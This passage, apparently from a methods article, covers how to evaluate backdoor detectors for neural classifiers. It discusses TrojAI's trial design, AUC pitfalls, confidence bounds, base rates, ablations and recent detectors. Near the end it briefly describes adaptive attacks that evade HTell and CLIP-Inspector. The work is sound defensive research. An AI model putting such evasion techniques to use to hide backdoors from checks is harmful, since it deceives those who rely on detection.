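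In a constructed example, five clean models score 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14, and five backdoored ones score 0.04, 0.12, 0.35, 0.61 and 0.93. The backdoored model scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. A threshold of 0.15 detects three of the five backdoors without a false alarm. A threshold of 0.10 detects four but also flags one clean model.

The AUC alone can mislead, because it includes thresholds nobody would use. Suppose one detector gives 80% of backdoored models very high scores and scores the remaining 20% exactly like clean models. Its AUC is 0.90, and with 5% false alarms it detects 81% of the backdoors. Another detector raises the scores of all backdoored models by the same moderate amount. If the scores are normally distributed and its AUC is also 0.90, it detects only about 57% at the same false-alarm rate.

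Nulling probably finds some backdoors easily and others not at all. The trial should therefore report the detection rate at 5% false alarms separately for each type of trigger, with the AUC as a supplement. An average over all types mostly depends on how many easily detected triggers, such as white squares, the tester included.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI is the largest published example of such a trial. Over the whole programme, its evaluation team generated 19,264 models for image, text, game-playing and security tasks, and roughly half of them had backdoors. The five image-classification rounds for detectors had these numbers of models:

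| Round | Date | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 | February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 11 | September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

The teams received the training models and developed their detectors before submitting them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the submitted programs on hidden test models, using machines with no network connection, so the teams could not examine those models by hand. But a team could submit roughly every twelve hours and adjust its detector to the resulting scores, so NIST also kept a holdout set to check for such tuning.

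#### Changing the metric

At first the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gave a probability $q$ that a model was backdoored, and its penalty was $-\ln q$ if the model was backdoored and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it was clean. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 per model, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3 and an answer of 0.999999 gives 13.8, although both lead to the same false alarm. Teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip extreme values. The programme eventually made the AUC its main metric.

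One weight-analysis method shows how far the two metrics can diverge. In round 18, on malware detectors, it had an AUC of 0.72, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than always answering 0.5.

#### Overfitting

Reese and colleagues compared the teams' results on the training, test and holdout models in round 4. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout models. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and met the round's target. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, so the teams had fitted them too closely to the training models. Test results were not significantly better than holdout results, so there was no sign that the teams had extracted information about the hidden models through repeated submissions.

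A nulling tester has fewer settings to fit than a team training a neural network on 1,000 models, but can still easily overfit when choosing the fills, patch sizes, confidence cutoff and score. If the test detects 90% of the backdoored development models but only 60% of the backdoored test models with familiar triggers, overfitting is a likely cause.

#### Sensitivity to the models' settings

The NIST team also tried to identify which model properties make a detector fail. Rounds averaged about 50 recorded settings, such as the architecture and the share of triggered training images, and each setting had an average of 107 possible values. Plotting the average error for each setting hid the interactions between settings. A method based on correlations needed two subjective cutoffs, and the team couldn't replicate the method's findings with the next approach.

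They settled on decision trees, training one for each detector to predict from a model's settings whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction. They normally included only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. A nulling trial can use the same method if the tester records each trigger's size, colour, position and share of the training data from the start.

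Network size was one such property for weight analysis. With the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. The programme's researchers suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many small changes more easily in a large network. They also warn that the detector has more features to learn from in larger models, so it needs more training examples, and that different architectures aren't strictly comparable. Nulling doesn't examine weights, so the effect may not apply to it, but a trial should include networks of several sizes.

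#### Transfer between domains

Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work for images often fail for text or other domains, and that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work. The same weight-analysis pipeline had an AUC of 0.99 for one set of malware detectors, 0.99 and 0.95 for two sets of game-playing agents, 0.95 for language models and 0.75 for object detectors. The AUC of 0.72 came from a later set of malware detectors, so results varied within a domain too. The pipeline learns from each round's own training models, so these figures measure how well the approach adapts, and a detector moved to a new domain without retraining could do worse. A good result for nulling on small photographs would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on medical scans, and weaker evidence for text.

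### What a small trial can support

Suppose a trial produces no false alarms in 30 clean models. The true false-alarm rate could still be fairly high, because a test with a rate of $f$ gives no false alarms in $n$ independent models with probability $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean models, none flagged | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
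|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

MM-BD raised no false alarms on 30 CIFAR-100 models, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The first TrojAI round had about 50 clean test models, so flagging none of them would limit a detector's rate to about 6%.

Detection rates are just as uncertain. If the 300 backdoored models in the constructed trial are split evenly among six trigger types, each type has 50 models. Detecting 45 of them gives a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%, so a difference of a few percentage points between trigger types could easily be due to chance.

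These calculations treat the models as independent. Ten models trained on the same data with the same settings provide less information than ten from different suppliers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### When backdoors are rare

In a trial, half the models may be backdoored, but a buyer might expect one in a hundred or fewer. Let $\pi$ be the share of backdoored models, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is

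$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 90 of the backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of those 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. If half the models were backdoored, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same test's alarms would be correct.

If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing that the rate is this low requires a trial of about 330 clean models with no false alarms. A conformal threshold needs at least 110 reference models to produce a p-value that small.

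A negative result is more reassuring, but mostly because backdoors were already rare. The test passes 9,415 of the 10,000 models, including ten with backdoors, so the chance that a model is backdoored falls from one in 100 to about one in 940 once it passes. This assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to the attacks the buyer faces. If attackers use faint patterns that nulling detects no more often than it flags clean models, the chance stays at one in 100 even after a model passes.

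### Does nulling itself matter?

A test with a high detection rate may work for a different reason than its designer intended. Any strong disturbance to the image might reveal backdoors equally well, in which case the tester could add noise instead of searching through patches. An ablation study can check for this by changing one element of the test at a time and measuring the effect on detection.

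| Version | If it detects as many backdoors |
|---|---|
| Random noise over the whole image | Removing separate parts has no advantage |
| Patches filled with noise | An empty-looking fill isn't necessary |
| Patches filled with pieces of other photographs | Lost evidence probably matters more than the fill's resemblance to a trigger |
| One fill instead of four | The extra colours aren't worth their cost |
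| Single patches instead of groups | Joint effects are rare in these models |

Each version needs its own threshold from the reference models, because noise and black squares disturb clean models to different degrees. Each should also get the same number of model runs. Nulling 64 patches with four fills takes 256 altered images for each photograph, so the noise version should get 256 draws and the single-fill version 256 different patches or windows. Otherwise one version might do better only because it had more attempts.

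The tester should run the versions on the same models and look at the models on which they disagree. Suppose nulling detects 70 of 100 backdoors and noise detects 60. If nulling found 12 that noise missed and noise found two that nulling missed, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if either version were equally likely to win each disagreement. If the numbers were 35 and 25, the chance would be about a quarter, although the difference in detection is still ten points. In that case the versions mostly find different backdoors, and using both could be worthwhile.

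An ablation can't show which of a detector's settings matter if every version detects every backdoor. *DeBackdoor* avoided this by deliberately giving its detector too few search steps while comparing its other settings. A tester who removes parts of the input could make detection harder by using fewer images, or triggers that work only 70% of the time.

### Three recent detectors

A trial of nulling would also have to show whether the test is worth using when other detectors are available. Three recent detectors require different things from the tester.

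*DeBackdoor* is the closest to nulling in the access it needs, since it uses only the model's confidences. The defender names a class and a type of trigger, such as a patch or a warp, and starts with a random trigger of that type. The program changes the trigger slightly, applies it to a batch of 32 clean images, and keeps the change if it makes the trigger more effective. Early in the search it also accepts many changes for the worse, which helps it escape dead ends. (This is known as simulated annealing.) To measure small improvements, it replaces the attack success rate with a smooth version:

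$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}},\qquad \delta(x)=p_t(x')-\max_{k\ne t}p_k(x')$$

Here $x'$ is one of the $b$ images with the candidate trigger, $t$ is the class under test, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the score switches from 0 to 1. Raising the confidence in $t$ from 5% to 30% therefore increases the score somewhat, even if no image has changed class yet.

The team tested it on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, using 125 clean and 62 backdoored models for each combination of attack and image collection. The AUC was 1.0 in every case except patches on handwritten digits, where it was 0.9. Those patches could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels on a 28 by 28 image, which is enough to redraw a digit, so the search also found effective patches for clean models. All the wrongly predicted targets for these digits were the class "8", which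 is an example of a natural trojan.

A perfect AUC does not guarantee that a given threshold works. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each image, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was also 1.0. But when the attack had a single target class, the best triggers found for the backdoored models scored only 75% on average, so the 95% threshold the team used for warping triggers would have missed at least some of these models.

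*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a detector that decides whether a model has a backdoor without using any images. Most image classifiers have a backbone, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into logits. HTell feeds lists of random numbers straight into the head and, for most architectures, averages the confidence in each class. If one class's average is above a threshold, HTell flags the model. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so random features land there too often.

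HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and falsely flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per model. The 2.11% is nine models, so the true false-alarm rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The researchers set the probes and thresholds for each architecture using another 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and they acknowledge that this is difficult for new architectures. The best type of noise also varied by architecture. For one ResNet, uniformly distributed noise detected 99.1% of the backdoors, compared with 81.3% for normally distributed noise. For a variant called PreactResNet, normally distributed noise did better, detecting 98.1% compared with 57.1%. The best fill for nulling may also depend on the architecture, which is a reason to run the ablations on each architecture separately.

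*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specialised kind of classifier. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and a company can adapt it to its own classes by training a small extra network that adjusts the descriptions. An attacker can hide a backdoor in this extra network and leave the rest of CLIP untouched. For each class, the detector uses gradients to search for a faint pattern that makes the classifier assign unrelated pictures to that class. A class stands out if the pattern works on many pictures and the search finds it easily.

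CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. Because 40 of the models had backdoors, a detector that flagged every model would have been right 40 times. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the backdoored models and flagged one of the ten clean ones. With so few clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. Jindal and colleagues attribute the three errors to tasks with classes that are hard to tell apart.

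The table compares what the methods require. The nulling figures come from the running example, with single patches and four fills.

| Method | Access to the model | Images | Other models | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nulling | Confidences for all classes | 100 clean | 19 clean | 25,600 runs for each of 20 models | None |
| *DeBackdoor* | Confidences for all classes | 32 clean | None | Up to 10,000 steps, about a minute or less per class | AUC of 0.9 to 1.0 on the challenge models |
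| HTell | Separate access to the head | None | 85 clean and 485 backdoored for calibration | 12.69 milliseconds | 99.03% detection, 2.11% false alarms |
| CLIP-Inspector | Weights and gradients | 1,000 unlabelled | None required | Under an hour for 50 classes | 47 of 50 models correct |

The three teams measured time on different graphics processors, and HTell's figure excludes the training of its calibration models. Running *DeBackdoor* for 10,000 steps with 32 images takes at least 320,000 model runs per class, or 3.2 million for ten classes. Nulling takes 512,000 runs for the suspect and its reference models together. A tester can reuse the reference results for the next suspect on the same task, which needs only another 25,600 runs. But someone has to train the reference models for nulling, and *DeBackdoor* uses its extra runs for a search that can find patterned triggers, which a fixed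 set of flat fills would probably miss.

Two of the teams also tested attackers who knew the detector. HTell's detection rate dropped to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs when the attacker first trained a clean model, then froze its head while adding the backdoor. Probing one layer earlier restored the rate to about 90%. Jindal and colleagues trained models to respond to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered copies. This lowered the average attack success rate from 98% to 64%, and they report that CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. Nulling relies on slightly altered triggers, so a trial of nulling should include this attack.

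These results can't be used to rank nulling against other detectors, because each team chose its own models, attacks and thresholds. In its own paper, for example, MM-BD detected 91.3% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 11.3% false alarms. When Yu and colleagues ran it on their CIFAR-10 models with retuned thresholds, it detected 31.9% with 26.0% false alarms. Their collection covered other attacks and architectures, and MM-BD was a rival method. In a fair comparison, an evaluator who designed none of the detectors would run them all on the same hidden models, at the same false-alarm rate.
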